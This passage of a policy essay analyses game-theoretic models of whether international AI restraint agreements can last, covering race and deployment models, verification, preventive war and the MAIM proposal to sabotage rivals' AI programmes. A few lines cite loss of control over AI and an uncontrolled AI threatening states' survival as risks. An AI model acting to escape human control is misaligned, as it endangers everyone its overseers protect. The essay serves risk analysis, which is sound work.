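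Such a difference could arise if coding is only part of the work behind each release. Suppose coding makes up 36% of that work, and people do the rest at their old speed. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast, the total time falls by about 23%, which allows 30% more releases. Even instant coding would allow only 56% more.

But if a holdout also handed testing, review and decisions to AI, and these became 2.8 times as fast too, its releases would rise by the full 180%. It would then produce more than twice as much as a member that used AI only for coding. Most of the possible gain in this example comes from the steps that an agreement on delegation would be most likely to reserve for people.

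The 36% figure is invented, and some steps may be impossible to speed up. Removing human checks could also let more errors through, making some of the extra output worthless. Fearon points out that delays in governments and armies often arise because people disagree about what to do. A ruler who let AI decide might avoid some of those disputes but would risk large mistakes.

Cheaper models could let a party outside the agreement delegate more work to AI. AISI compared Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 on cyber tasks that both always solved, and calculated a cost per task of $15.17 for Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2 at advertised prices. For the same money, a party using GLM-5.2 could do about two and a half times as many of these tasks, if it had enough chips.

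### Which readings imply a large, rapid shift?

If followers depend on the leaders' models and remain short of chips, a pause of several months mainly shrinks the leaders' lead. A 30% gain from delegation wouldn't transform the balance of power either. Even a long pause might not shift power enough to make war rational between nuclear powers whose forces can survive an attack, since war would destroy so much.

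Power would shift far and fast toward a holdout only if it kept advancing without others to copy, AI sped up its research, and it turned the results into military or economic power before the members could restart their own programmes. The shift would be largest if AI also undermined nuclear retaliation. The holdout could do serious harm to a company, or to a state without nuclear protection, with a smaller advantage.

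Leaving an agreement requires less than this, because exit usually does a state much less damage than war. Whether a member leaves also depends on what its leaders expect. In the volume that includes Fearon's chapter, Karl Mueller argues that beliefs about AI can drive a state to attack even if they are wrong, and Patell and Guest make a similar point about the fear of a decisive advantage. The same fear could drive a member out of an agreement. As in the timing model, even a small chance of missing the last moment to leave could be enough, if leaving would still let the member catch up.

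## What do models of the AI race say about whether restraint can last?

Researchers who formally model a race to AGI disagree about whether fear of a catastrophe can slow it. In some models, restraint becomes stable once the shared danger is large enough, but in another the size of the danger makes no difference. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about what a rival will do if one side holds back.

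### Two countries choosing how fast to go

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, start with two countries that each make one choice at the same time. A country can follow a baseline strategy or an accelerated one, which is faster because it puts less effort into reducing risk. One of the two will certainly develop AGI first. The payoffs depend on four quantities:

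- A is what the country that gets there first receives.
- B is what the other country receives, for instance by adopting the technology later.
- x is the chance that a country on the baseline strategy gets there first when the other accelerates. It is below 0.5. If both choose the same strategy, each has an even chance.
- c is the cost that both countries bear if either accelerates. It covers dangers such as misuse, loss of control over the AI and war between great powers.

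If the rival stays at baseline, a country that accelerates raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. This is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), which we can call the racing gain, R. But accelerating also creates the cost c, so it pays only if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

If the rival accelerates, both countries will bear c anyway. Accelerating too raises a country's chance of being first from x to 0.5 without adding to c, so matching the rival's speed is always better.

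Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3. The racing gain is then 0.2 × 80 = 16. The table gives one country's payoff for two values of c.

| This country | Its rival | Payoff if c is 10 | Payoff if c is 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | Baseline | 60 | 60 |
| Accelerated | Baseline | 66 | 46 |
| Baseline | Accelerated | 34 | 14 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 50 | 30 |

When c is 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and both end up with 50 instead of 60. When c is 30, a country prefers the baseline as long as its rival sticks to it too. This is a coordination game with two stable outcomes, one in which both countries hold back and one in which both race.

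The payoffs also determine how much a country must trust its rival before holding back. It should hold back if the chance that its rival will do the same is above R/c. With R at 16, that threshold is about 53% if c is 30 and 20% if c is 80. If c is below 16, the threshold is above 100%, so no amount of trust is enough.

Both countries have to see the danger for restraint to last. If one believes that c is 10 and the other believes it is 30, the first will accelerate whatever the other does, and the second's best response is to accelerate too. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries share the same assessment, and they list differing perceptions as a limitation of the model.

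A smaller gap between first and second place also makes restraint easier to sustain. If the runner-up could quickly copy the winner's technology, raising B from 20 to 60, the racing gain would fall to 8, and even a cost of 10 would be enough to make mutual restraint stable.

Racing is always the best reply to racing in this model because a second racer adds nothing to the danger. If each country that accelerated added 20 to the cost, restraint would be better whatever the rival did. Against a rival that holds back, accelerating would bring 56 and restraint 60. Against a rival that races, accelerating would bring 20 and restraint 24. Which version is more realistic depends on where the danger comes from. If the main risk is that whoever finishes first builds a flawed system, a second racer may add little. If the danger comes from accidents and misuse along the way, each racer probably adds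 to it.

### When AGI could arrive in any round

In the second version of the model, the countries choose again in every round until one of them develops AGI. Write h for the chance that AGI arrives in a given round. In rounds when it does not arrive, each country earns a return from ordinary AI progress. The return is C if both hold back, D if both accelerate and F for a country that accelerates alone. Suppose the countries agree to hold back and that, if either accelerates, both will do so from then on. The agreement holds if

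c + [(1 − h)/h](C − D) > hR + (1 − h)(F − D)

The left side is what a country loses by defecting. After a breakdown, both countries will be racing when AGI arrives, so the cost c becomes certain, and D replaces C in the rounds before then. The right side is what the defector gains by accelerating alone for one round.

As an example, the prisoner's dilemma above could have R = 16, c = 10, C = 2, D = 1 and F = 3. If h is 10%, the left side is 19 and the right side is 3.4, so restraint is easy to sustain. At 50%, restraint still holds, with 11 on the left and 9 on the right. It fails once h is above about 62%, because a defector then has little time left to suffer for its choice. If c were 30, restraint would hold at any value of h.

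Abraham and colleagues keep h fixed but note that it could change as technology advances. If both countries could foresee h rising past the level at which restraint fails, the agreement could break before that happened, as in the earlier example of two partners who know their risk is about to double.

In this model, accelerating changes which country develops AGI but not when it arrives. Restraint therefore makes the race safer but does not pause it. An agreement to stop development would lower h, which would make the agreement easier to keep. A non-member that kept building would remove much of this benefit, because AGI could then arrive even if both members stopped.

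### Why a shared catastrophe might deter nobody

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers a later point, when the race is under way and each side has to decide whether to deploy an AGI system. The system is worth V if it works safely, which happens with probability π. More time spent on safety research raises π, though by less and less. Deploying costs I, and an unsafe system costs each side K, no matter which of them deployed it. The side that doesn't deploy, the follower, gets a share S of the value. The expected payoffs are:

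- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)K − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)K

If V = 50, π = 0.8, I = 10, K = 200 and the leader takes everything (S = 0), the leader's expected payoff is 40 − 40 − 10 = −10 and the follower's is −40. Each side would rather deploy, with an expected loss of 10, than face an expected loss of 40 when the other deploys.

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − π)K, is in both payoffs, so it cancels out when a side compares leading with following. The difference between the payoffs is πV − I, or 30, and it would still be 30 if the catastrophe were ten times worse. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

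Leading is better than following once V is above 12.5, but deploying is worth its risks to the leader only once V is above 62.5. Tan calls the range between these values the suicide region, where rational players deploy even though they expect to lose by it. Greater danger would widen the region. If K doubled, the lower limit would stay at 12.5 but the upper limit would rise to 112.5. Counting both sides' losses at the original K, deployment is worthwhile only if V is above 112.5.

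Tan contrasts the AI race with a nuclear standoff. A state that holds off on a first strike expects to survive if its rival does the same, so the damage a nuclear war would do is purely a reason not to strike. In Tan's model of the AI race, waiting doesn't protect a side from catastrophe, because the other side deploys anyway.

The incentive to deploy is stronger if each side believes it is more careful than the other. Suppose a developer thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70% chance. Its expected loss from following is then 60, so leading is better by 50 instead of 30. It would deploy even a system with no economic value, because it would expect to lose 50 by leading and 60 by following. Tan calls the extra 20 the saviour premium, and it grows with K. A developer that is very afraid of a catastrophe may therefore be the most determined to deploy first.

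Tan also concludes that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race by itself. Both sides might then believe that K is larger, but K does not affect their choice.

### What if the rival would also wait?

Tan treats the rival's acceleration as a given. The cancellation depends on this assumption, because Tan compares deploying only with letting the rival deploy, and not with the possibility that neither side deploys.

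Suppose the rival will hold back with probability q if this side does, and that both get 0 if neither deploys. In the example, deploying is still worth −10. Waiting is worth −40 if the rival deploys and 0 if it doesn't, so waiting is better if q is above 75%. In symbols, with S at 0, the condition is

q > (πV − I) / [(1 − π)K]

When q is above 0, a worse catastrophe makes restraint easier. If K doubles to 400, for example, the required trust falls from 75% to 37.5%. Tan's result therefore holds exactly only when q is 0.

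The same rule appears in Abraham and colleagues' model, where the trust that restraint requires equals the gain from going first divided by the shared cost. The two models differ mainly in what a side expects its rival to do. The rule also weakens the claim about limited disasters. If an accident frightened both governments, and each could see that the other was frightened, it might raise q as well as K.

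The saviour premium makes restraint harder but not impossible. If a developer's own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70% chance, the developer should wait when q is above 83%. If K doubles, the threshold falls to 58%.

According to Tan, the leader can ignore the race and wait until deploying is worth the risk if monitoring confirms that a rival will be unable to deploy for a long time. Tan is much less hopeful about voluntary pauses because they leave the payoffs unchanged. But a pause that each side can verify changes what each expects to happen if it waits, and that may be enough to make restraint last.

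Monitoring also creates a new danger near the end of the race, because a lagging side that learns its rival is almost ready may rush out an unsafe system first. Tan calls this a breakout. It requires the lagging side to have a system it can deploy, and a party that has kept to limits on development may not have one.

### Liability and sharing the prize

One of Tan's two proposals for closing the suicide region is to make the deployer liable for an extra sum that its rival doesn't owe. Since this sum appears only in the leader's payoff, it doesn't cancel out. The liability has to be 2K (400 in the example) to delay deployment until it is worthwhile for both sides together.

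Tan acknowledges that nobody could pay twice the cost of a global catastrophe. A smaller liability would still raise the value at which a side deploys, and the full amount might be feasible for disasters that people survive. Tan suggests that developers place the money with an independent custodian before they deploy.

Tan's formula and this proposal differ in when a developer loses the money. In the formula, the developer loses it only if the deployed system turns out to be unsafe, which has a 20% chance in the example. Under the proposal, the developer forfeits it whenever it deploys without an independent safety certificate, even if the system turns out to be safe. Because this loss is certain, it needs to be only a fifth as large to have the same effect, so a deposit of 80 would be enough.

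The other remedy is to guarantee the follower a share of the prize. The share that closes the region is

S = (1 − π)K / [I + 2(1 − π)K]

This comes to 40/90, or about 44%. It approaches one half as K grows, and at one half nobody gains by deploying first. A smaller share would still make restraint easier. If the follower received 30%, a side would need to be only about 21% sure that its rival would wait, compared with 75% when the winner takes everything.

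The winner might refuse to hand over the share once it had become much stronger than everyone else. This is the commitment problem from the theory of war, and Tan's model leaves it out by treating S as fixed. Money that a custodian already holds partly avoids this problem. The model also assumes that the follower gets almost nothing, which Fearon's doubts about decisive advantages call into question.

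### Why verification loses force as AGI appears near

Sytsma and Moon's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (RAND, 2026) models a race in which two states can cheat secretly. In the first stage, each state chooses how closely to oversee its own AI industry, beyond what its domestic policy already requires. The second stage is a series of periods that continues until AGI arrives. In each period, a state can comply, race openly or cheat secretly, and neither state can directly observe whether the other is complying.

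In these models, verification deters cheating less once the rivals believe that AGI is near, because even if inspectors catch a cheat, little time remains to punish it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a state gains 2 from one period of secret racing but, if detected, loses 1 in every later period until AGI arrives. The table shows how likely detection must be to deter cheating, first with this punishment alone and then with an added penalty of 3 that would still apply after AGI arrives.

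| Chance that AGI arrives each period | Expected periods left for punishment | Detection needed | Detection needed with a later penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 19 | 11% | 9% |
| 10% | 9 | 22% | 17% |
| 20% | 4 | 50% | 29% |
| 40% | 1.5 | Not possible | 44% |
| 60% | 0.7 | Not possible | 55% |

Once AGI has more than a one-in-three chance of arriving each period, even perfect detection fails to deter cheating without the later penalty. Sytsma and Moon likewise conclude that, when AGI seems imminent, only measures tied to what happens after it arrives may still deter cheating. They advise states to create such measures early, while ordinary punishment can still back them up. However, like Tan's prize-sharing, a later penalty may be impossible to enforce if cheating gives the cheater a decisive strategic advantage.

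Fear of catastrophe helps sustain restraint, because a state has less reason to cheat if it would share in the danger its cheating creates. If the added danger reduced the gain from 2 to 0.5, a 33% chance of detection would be enough to deter cheating even when AGI had a 40% chance of arriving each period. But Sytsma and Moon find that only detection can deter a state that cheats to reach AGI first.

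This result depends on how close the rivals think AGI is. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that much of the danger comes from a long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, and that faster development could therefore make the world more stable. An agreement would be especially hard to sustain through a long period in which AGI always seemed about to arrive, because verification would be weak throughout.

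#### Restraint can fail before it begins

Sytsma and Moon treat domestic oversight as a condition for restraint between states, because a government that doesn't know what its own companies are doing can't prove to others that they comply. But oversight is costly, and it leads to restraint only if the other state builds it too.

Suppose mutual restraint is worth 5 to each state and building oversight is a burden of 3 to each. Each gains 2 if both build it, but a state that builds it alone loses 3. A state should therefore build it only if the other is more than 60% likely to do so, and two states that doubt each other may both decline. If the burden is 1 for one state and 6 for the other, there will be no agreement, however much the first state wants one. In Sytsma and Moon's model too, the state that finds transparency more burdensome determines whether restraint is feasible.

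War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* argues that if a lead in AI could become decisive, the leading country has no incentive to join a monitoring scheme that would warn its rival. Monitoring is more plausible when neither side can be sure that a lead will last.

### Adding sabotage and first strikes

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players in a game. Mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but in the dominant outcome the two countries sabotage each other.

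Restraint breaks down when each country gains from sabotage whatever the other does. Suppose each has a payoff of 6 if neither interferes, and sabotage adds 1 to the saboteur's payoff and takes 4 from the victim's. Sabotage then raises a country's payoff from 6 to 7 if the other refrains, and from 2 to 3 if it doesn't. Both therefore sabotage, and each ends up with 3 instead of 6.

Root then adds repeated play, preemptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might make possible, and finds that each makes the competition worse. The result for repeated play is surprising, because repetition makes restraint possible in Abraham and colleagues' model. One possible explanation is that a side that falls behind early may be too weak to punish its rival later. When Root includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous systems, cooperation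 may become possible again.

A threat of sabotage matters only if a country can carry it out. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* expresses doubt that either power could do so credibly. If sabotage is ineffective or too risky, leaving an agreement becomes the more practical response to a rival's progress.

### Is mutual restraint the rational choice?

Some more hopeful writers describe the race as a problem of trust. In Fortune (2026), Boris Babic and Brian Wong compare AI competition to a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. Both do better by hunting the stag together, and neither gains by leaving while the other stays. For the United States and China, they see the reward for cooperating partly as avoiding dangerous mistakes, such as escalating because one side has overestimated the threat from the other.

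Abraham and colleagues find that the AI race is a coordination game when the perceived danger is large. This kind of game is also called a trust dilemma, because each side prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to race.

Whether the real race has this structure depends on how attractive victory would be. Winning is worth less if the leading country might provoke an attack before it finishes, lose control of its own system, or give the people who run that system enough power to override the country's laws and elections. If A fell from 100 to 60 in the first example, the racing gain would fall from 16 to 8. A shared cost of 10 would then turn the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, although each side would still need to be 80% sure that the other would hold back.

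Martin and Kelly (2026) go further in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, arguing that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. In Abraham and colleagues' model, mutual restraint is rational only if c is greater than R and each side trusts the other enough. A country that holds back while its rival races gets 14 in that example, the worst payoff. In their second article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly address trust by arguing that outsiders could verify and audit limits on frontier development.

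Frelinger and Mueller (2026) write in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that expecting the first state to reach AGI to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage could drive an all-out race. Statements by American officials suggest that they see a large gain from racing and little chance that China will hold back. President Trump has repeatedly said that the country that leads in AI "wins", according to *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (Associated Press, 2026). His adviser David Sacks said of China that "we don’t have trust and we can’t verify". A government with these beliefs would race in any of these models.

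Lawfare argues that a close contest could favour a truce, because cooperation would help both superpowers obtain transformative AI at around the same time and so preserve the balance of power. That would remove the power shift that makes early exit attractive. However, a close contest also makes a short burst of speed more likely to decide the winner, so either side may still be tempted to break the truce.

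Young (2025), in *Who's Driving?*, explains why an agreement could become more stable as it grows. Shared investments in safety are worth more when more parties take part, and with the right design, each party can do better by cooperating than by defecting, whatever the others do. The same effect could speed up a collapse. Suppose each member gains 2 from staying for every other member, and would gain 5 from leaving. With four members, staying is worth 6, so nobody leaves. If one leaves for some other reason, staying is worth only 4 to each of the remaining three, so they leave too.

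### What the models imply about leaving early

None of these models has a separate option to withdraw from an agreement after giving notice, so exit has to be inferred from their results about racing, deploying and cheating. The models differ on when restraint ends. In Abraham and colleagues' repeated game, it ends when AGI becomes likely enough in the current round, or earlier if both countries can see that moment coming. Tan expects the side that is behind to move when it learns that its rival is nearly ready. In Sytsma and Moon's model, states near the end of the race may cheat covertly as well as race openly, because a state that expects no time for punishment has little to fear from being caught. In Root's model, the players attack each other's programmes, and may do so before either is close to AGI.

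A party that first has to rebuild its research programme would need to decide earlier than any of the models predict, as in the timing model.

The models also have only two players, both of whom could join the agreement. If a party has one partner inside the agreement and one rival outside it, its decision depends on how likely it thinks both are to hold back. In the example that required 53%, a party certain of its partner could still leave if it thought the outside rival had only a 50% chance of stopping. Perfect inspections inside the agreement would not change this. Tan notes that the catastrophe still cancels out with more than two players, but this again assumes that somebody will deploy.

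If the holdout is certain to keep racing, members have two reasons left to stay in the agreement. Their own racing might add to the danger, or they might be far enough ahead to win without racing. Suppose a member's racing would add 10 to the danger it faces, and being first is worth 80 more than being second. While the member is far ahead, racing might raise its chance of beating the holdout only from 90% to 95%. That gain is worth 4, less than the added danger, so the member stays. Once the holdout has closed part of the gap, racing might raise that chance from 70% to 85%. That gain is worth 12, more than the added danger, so the member leaves.

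*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, describes something similar in a model of unequal rivals from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of the model's four outcomes, called Subversion, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. The article reports that this outcome ends when the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as worse, but not when its supply of chips is cut. That finding may depend on details of the model. With payoffs like those of Abraham and colleagues, a laggard sprints only if the improvement in its chances, multiplied by the value of being first, is greater than the harm it expects. Losing chips would reduce that improvement, so it could also stop the sprint.

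## Could a threatened state stop a rival's AI programme instead of leaving the agreement?

If the members of an agreement could stop a holdout's AI programme, they could keep their own limits instead of leaving. They might not have to attack it, because a holdout builds AI by choice and the threat of an attack might persuade it to stop.

### When a rival can choose not to arm

Fearon and Powell treat a rival's rise as something that happens on its own, like economic growth. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, study rises that a state brings about by investing in weapons. If a state knows that the other side would see the investment and attack before the weapons were ready, the threat deters it from investing, and there is no war. In their model, war can happen only if one side is unsure whether the other is arming.

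Suppose new weapons would shift 12 units from B to A, and A must spend 6 to develop them. In a preventive war, B loses 4 and A loses 10, and the war ends any programme that A has. If B can see everything A does, arming leads to war and A loses 16 in total. A therefore doesn't arm, and B has no reason to attack.

If B can see nothing, neither side can settle on one course:

- If B never attacked, A would arm and gain 6.
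- If A always armed, B would attack, because losing 4 in a war is better than losing 12.
- If B always attacked, A would save itself the cost of arming, and B would be attacking for nothing.

In the only stable outcome, both sides act unpredictably. A arms a third of the time and B attacks half the time, and at those rates neither can do better by changing its behaviour. Two-thirds of B's attacks come when A is not arming.

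Even imperfect spying can deter A from arming. If B attacks only when it catches A arming, a 28% chance of being caught is enough to make arming worse for A than not arming.

Mistaken attacks are more common when war is less harmful to the attacker. If war reduced B's payoff by only 2, A would arm just one-sixth of the time, and five-sixths of B's attacks would hit A when it was not arming. Debs and Monteiro similarly find that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely states are to launch them against rivals that are not arming.

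Debs and Monteiro use the 2003 invasion of Iraq as an example. The evidence that Iraq was building nuclear, chemical or biological weapons was ambiguous, but American leaders thought such weapons would be very dangerous and expected a war to cost fairly little. Given those estimates, attacking without proof could be rational. Coe and Vaynman explain why Iraq could not show that it was innocent, while Debs and Monteiro explain why the United States did not wait for certainty. Neither account shows that the American estimates were reasonable, and the war cost far more than its planners expected.

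AI programmes are harder to deter than weapons programmes because they also make money. If a successful programme brought A another 15 in ordinary economic benefits, B would need a 57% chance of catching it, instead of 28%, to deter A.

### Slowing a rival without a war

A declining state can also try to slow its rival down. *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (Liu and Wen, 2021) discusses a model by Schram in which the declining state starts low-level conflicts that slow the power shift, which can resolve the commitment problem. If the shift is only just fast enough to cause war, slowing it slightly would prevent war. The declining state would still have to spend resources on the low-level conflict, and its rival might retaliate.

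Export controls on chips work in much the same way. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. Such controls slow a rival's programme without destroying anything, and a government can impose them without first proving that the rival is close to a breakthrough. They work only against a holdout that depends on foreign suppliers. As in the earlier calculation for a pause, even halving a holdout's pace may gain only a few months.

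Liu and Wen's own model is about a different kind of barrier, a trade barrier that the rising state keeps to make itself less worth attacking. Two countries share a market, and the rising one can remove its trade barriers whenever it likes. Removing them makes the market more valuable but also a bigger prize for the winner of a trade war.

Keeping the barriers can preserve peace, as an example with invented numbers shows. The market is worth 1 per period with free trade and 0.5 with barriers. With a discount factor of 0.9, permanent free trade is worth 10 and permanent barriers are worth 5. The declining country would win a trade war with probability 0.7 today but only 0.4 from next period on. Fighting lowers its payoff by 1, and the winner takes the whole market.

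- If the rising country removes its barriers today, fighting is worth 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 to the declining country. The best it can get by waiting is the whole market this period and a war payoff of 3 next period, which comes to 3.7 in today's terms. It fights.
- If the barriers stay up, a war would freeze them in place, so fighting is worth only 0.7 × 5 − 1 = 2.5. Waiting is worth at least 2.7, even if the declining country gets nothing this period. It doesn't fight.

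Once the power shift is over, the rising country can safely remove the barriers. The two countries lose 0.5 in trade because of the delay, much less than they would lose in a war.

The result depends on the assumption that a war would make it much harder to remove the barriers later. Liu and Wen apply the model to trade between the United States and China. Before China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, barriers held down the value of the Chinese market, and a trade war was not worth fighting. After China removed many of them, power kept shifting towards it, and the United States began a trade war in 2018. The sequence fits the model, but almost 17 years passed between the two events, so many other things could have caused the trade war.

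Unlike these barriers, chip controls slow the rival's rise, so they are closer to Schram's low-level conflict. The idea of making oneself a smaller prize also applies poorly to AI, because a state that attacked a rival's AI programme would mainly want to stop it, not take it over.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) set out the best-known proposal for deterring AI programmes by threat, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). If any state makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI alone, its rivals sabotage the attempt, for example by covertly degrading the training of a new model or physically damaging the infrastructure it runs on. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rivals would have a reason to act whether or not the state kept control of its superintelligence, because a state in control could dominate them and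 an uncontrolled AI could threaten their survival.

MAIM is partly a forecast and partly a policy. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to behave this way as AI becomes more powerful, but they also want governments to make the standoff safer. According to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), their plan has four main parts:

- rivals communicate and verify each other's claims;
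- each side prepares ways to sabotage the other's projects;
- companies build data centres in rural areas, where an attack would kill fewer civilians;
- each side watches the other's progress.

In Debs and Monteiro's terms, everyone can see the investment in this case. No state bids for dominance, because its rivals would notice and stop it. The arrangement fails if states can't see a bid coming or don't believe their rivals would stop one.

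The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) recalls mutual assured destruction, but MAIM depends on states being constantly ready to strike first. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that nuclear peace rested instead on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, which left neither with anything to gain by striking first.

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states deter rivals from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage their programmes. This threat could help enforce an AI agreement against states that never signed it, but it would also apply to members that left. A member that resumed work on advanced AI in response to a holdout would start to look like it was seeking dominance too, and its former partner might have the strongest reason to sabotage it. If members believed this, they would be less likely to leave openly and more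 likely to rebuild their programmes in secret.

### Could anyone carry out the threat?

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr restates objections to MAIM that he, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller raised in a RAND essay. One is that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A threat to start a nuclear war over a programme that has not yet hurt anyone is hard to believe.

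They also argue that a state might reach superintelligence before its rivals attacked and use it to block the attack. A state that expected this would have a reason to speed up its AI programme when threatened.

Hendrycks and colleagues put more weight on cyberattacks, which they consider a relatively easy way to spy on and sabotage a rival's project. A threat to ruin a training run is more believable than a threat to launch missiles at hundreds of buildings, but it may achieve much less. If a cyberattack delays the holdout by two months, and its AI would otherwise double in capability every four months, then the attack sets it back by half a doubling. To keep the programme from advancing, the attackers would have to succeed again every two months against a defender that learns from each attempt.

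States have rarely attacked nuclear programmes, even though these often depend on a few large facilities. AI work may be easier to disrupt for a while but harder to destroy, because copies of a model and the knowledge of how to build it can survive the loss of a data centre.

### Would a state know when to strike?

The essay on AI Frontiers is sympathetic to MAIM but argues that its advocates underestimate how hard it is to see what a rival is doing. Chips and data centres are fairly easy to count, but a country can also advance through better algorithms, new model designs or more efficient use of data. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior American officials said they were surprised that so few resources had produced so capable a model.

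Other difficulties add to this one:

- Progress could come in bursts too quick for spies to report and governments to discuss.
- At least a dozen American companies work on frontier AI, some of them at several sites, so a rival has many places to watch.
- A state that fears sabotage has reason to understate its progress, perhaps with deliberate disinformation.
- Spying meant to measure a rival's progress can also be used to steal its methods, so the rival may treat it as part of the race.

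Monitoring could also reveal where a programme is most vulnerable, much like the inspections that Coe and Vaynman studied.

Hendrycks and colleagues recognise some of these difficulties. They want states to learn to tell dangerous projects from acceptable ones, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs consumer services. They also hope AI will help with verification if development becomes less centralised. The objection on AI Frontiers is that such tools don't yet exist and might arrive only after AI has passed the critical thresholds.

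Suppose there is a 10% chance that a rival is close to a decisive breakthrough, and that intelligence agencies raise the alarm 80% of the time when it is close and 20% of the time when it isn't. When the alarm sounds, the chance that the rival is close is only about 31%, so more than two-thirds of attacks launched on an alarm would be mistakes.

A state might still attack. Waiting carries a 31% chance of a breakthrough, so attacking is the better choice if the breakthrough would harm the state more than about 3.25 times as much as the attack would. If agencies raise no alarm, the chance is about 2.7%, and the breakthrough would have to be 37 times as harmful as the attack. Leaders who believed that losing the race meant losing everything might think it was that harmful, and would then attack a rival that showed no sign of being close. Better intelligence would help much less with such leaders.

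### The danger of a hair trigger

A standing threat of sabotage can also create a reason to strike first. AI Frontiers describes how a state that thinks it is close to superintelligence would expect its rival to attack, and so consider attacking first. The rival can foresee this, so the threat of preventive action would also give both sides a preemptive motive.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr think the worst feature of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is that there is no obvious point at which AI becomes dangerous enough to justify an attack. Each side would study the other's progress with growing suspicion and could easily misread it. They warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". In Root's model, the two countries end up sabotaging each other, which is another reason to think that threats of attack might be carried out.

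Mazarr also thinks that MAIM prepares for the wrong danger. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, and at different times in different fields. In biology, for instance, researchers would still have to test what an AI proposed. No single advance would give its owner lasting control over everyone else. But gradual progress would not by itself remove the preventive motive, because slow shifts in power can cause war if they continue for long enough, as Krainin showed. Uneven progress is more reassuring, because if one country leads in some fields and its rival in others, part of the shift in power cancels out.

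He would rely mainly on resilience. A country could hide, disperse and defend its AI facilities, harden them against attack and keep spare capacity. He also wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Frelinger and Mueller likewise propose making the American AI industry more resilient, and draw on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

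Resilience and MAIM lead to opposite advice about data centres. Under MAIM, rivals need to be able to attack them, and building them in rural areas means an attack would kill fewer people. Resilience aims to make an attack pointless. If every country pursued it, preventive strikes would become less likely, but members of an agreement would also lose their means of stopping a holdout.

### Sabotage compared with leaving

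Suppose a member expects to lose 10 if it stays in the agreement while the holdout keeps building. If it leaves, it loses 8, including the protection it gives up. It could also stay and sabotage the holdout. The member then loses nothing if the sabotage works, but still loses 10 if the sabotage fails.

If sabotage carries no risk of war, it is better than leaving the agreement when it has more than a 20% chance of working. Even a small risk of war can change this. The table shows the probability of war at which sabotage is no better than leaving.

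| Chance that sabotage works | Expected loss without a war | War would cost 50 | War would cost 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 7 | 2% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 5 | 6% | 0.3% |
| 80% | 2 | 12% | 0.6% |

The last column applies to a holdout with nuclear weapons. Sabotage would be better than leaving only if the member were almost certain that the holdout would not retaliate with force. Leaving carries less of this risk, because a state that leaves has not attacked anyone. If the holdout also hardened its programme until sabotage had less than a 20% chance of working, leaving would be better even with no risk of war. Hardening therefore makes war less likely but may make exit more likely.

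Sabotage is also an option for only a few parties. A company can't lawfully attack a competitor's data centre, and most governments lack the means to disrupt a great power's AI programme.

### How likely is a preventive attack?

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether AGI could tempt states into war. They apply a framework of variables that shape the pressure for preventive action to AGI and work through three scenarios. They conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that states are more likely to launch a preventive attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. Both conclusions remained when the paper was later retitled *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

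The second finding is consistent with Powell's argument. A state with a monopoly on AGI is ahead, but it can still be the declining side in Powell's sense because its advantage will shrink as others catch up. AGI might also give its owner better weapons or better defences against retaliation. The state would then lose less in a war, so a smaller shift in power would give it reason to fight.

If a member waits until the holdout has AGI before restarting its own programme, the holdout may attack that programme to keep its monopoly. Leaving earlier would avoid this particular danger, so the possibility of preventive war adds to the case for early exit, even if members never consider attacking anyone.

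The danger depends heavily on what leaders believe. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists preventive war among the catastrophic risks of an AI race. It argues that states have an incentive to attack if they believe AGI gives a decisive strategic advantage, and that war is especially plausible if the rival cannot credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate them, which is the commitment problem in its original form. A leader who accepted Fearon's doubts about decisive advantages would have much less reason to attack.

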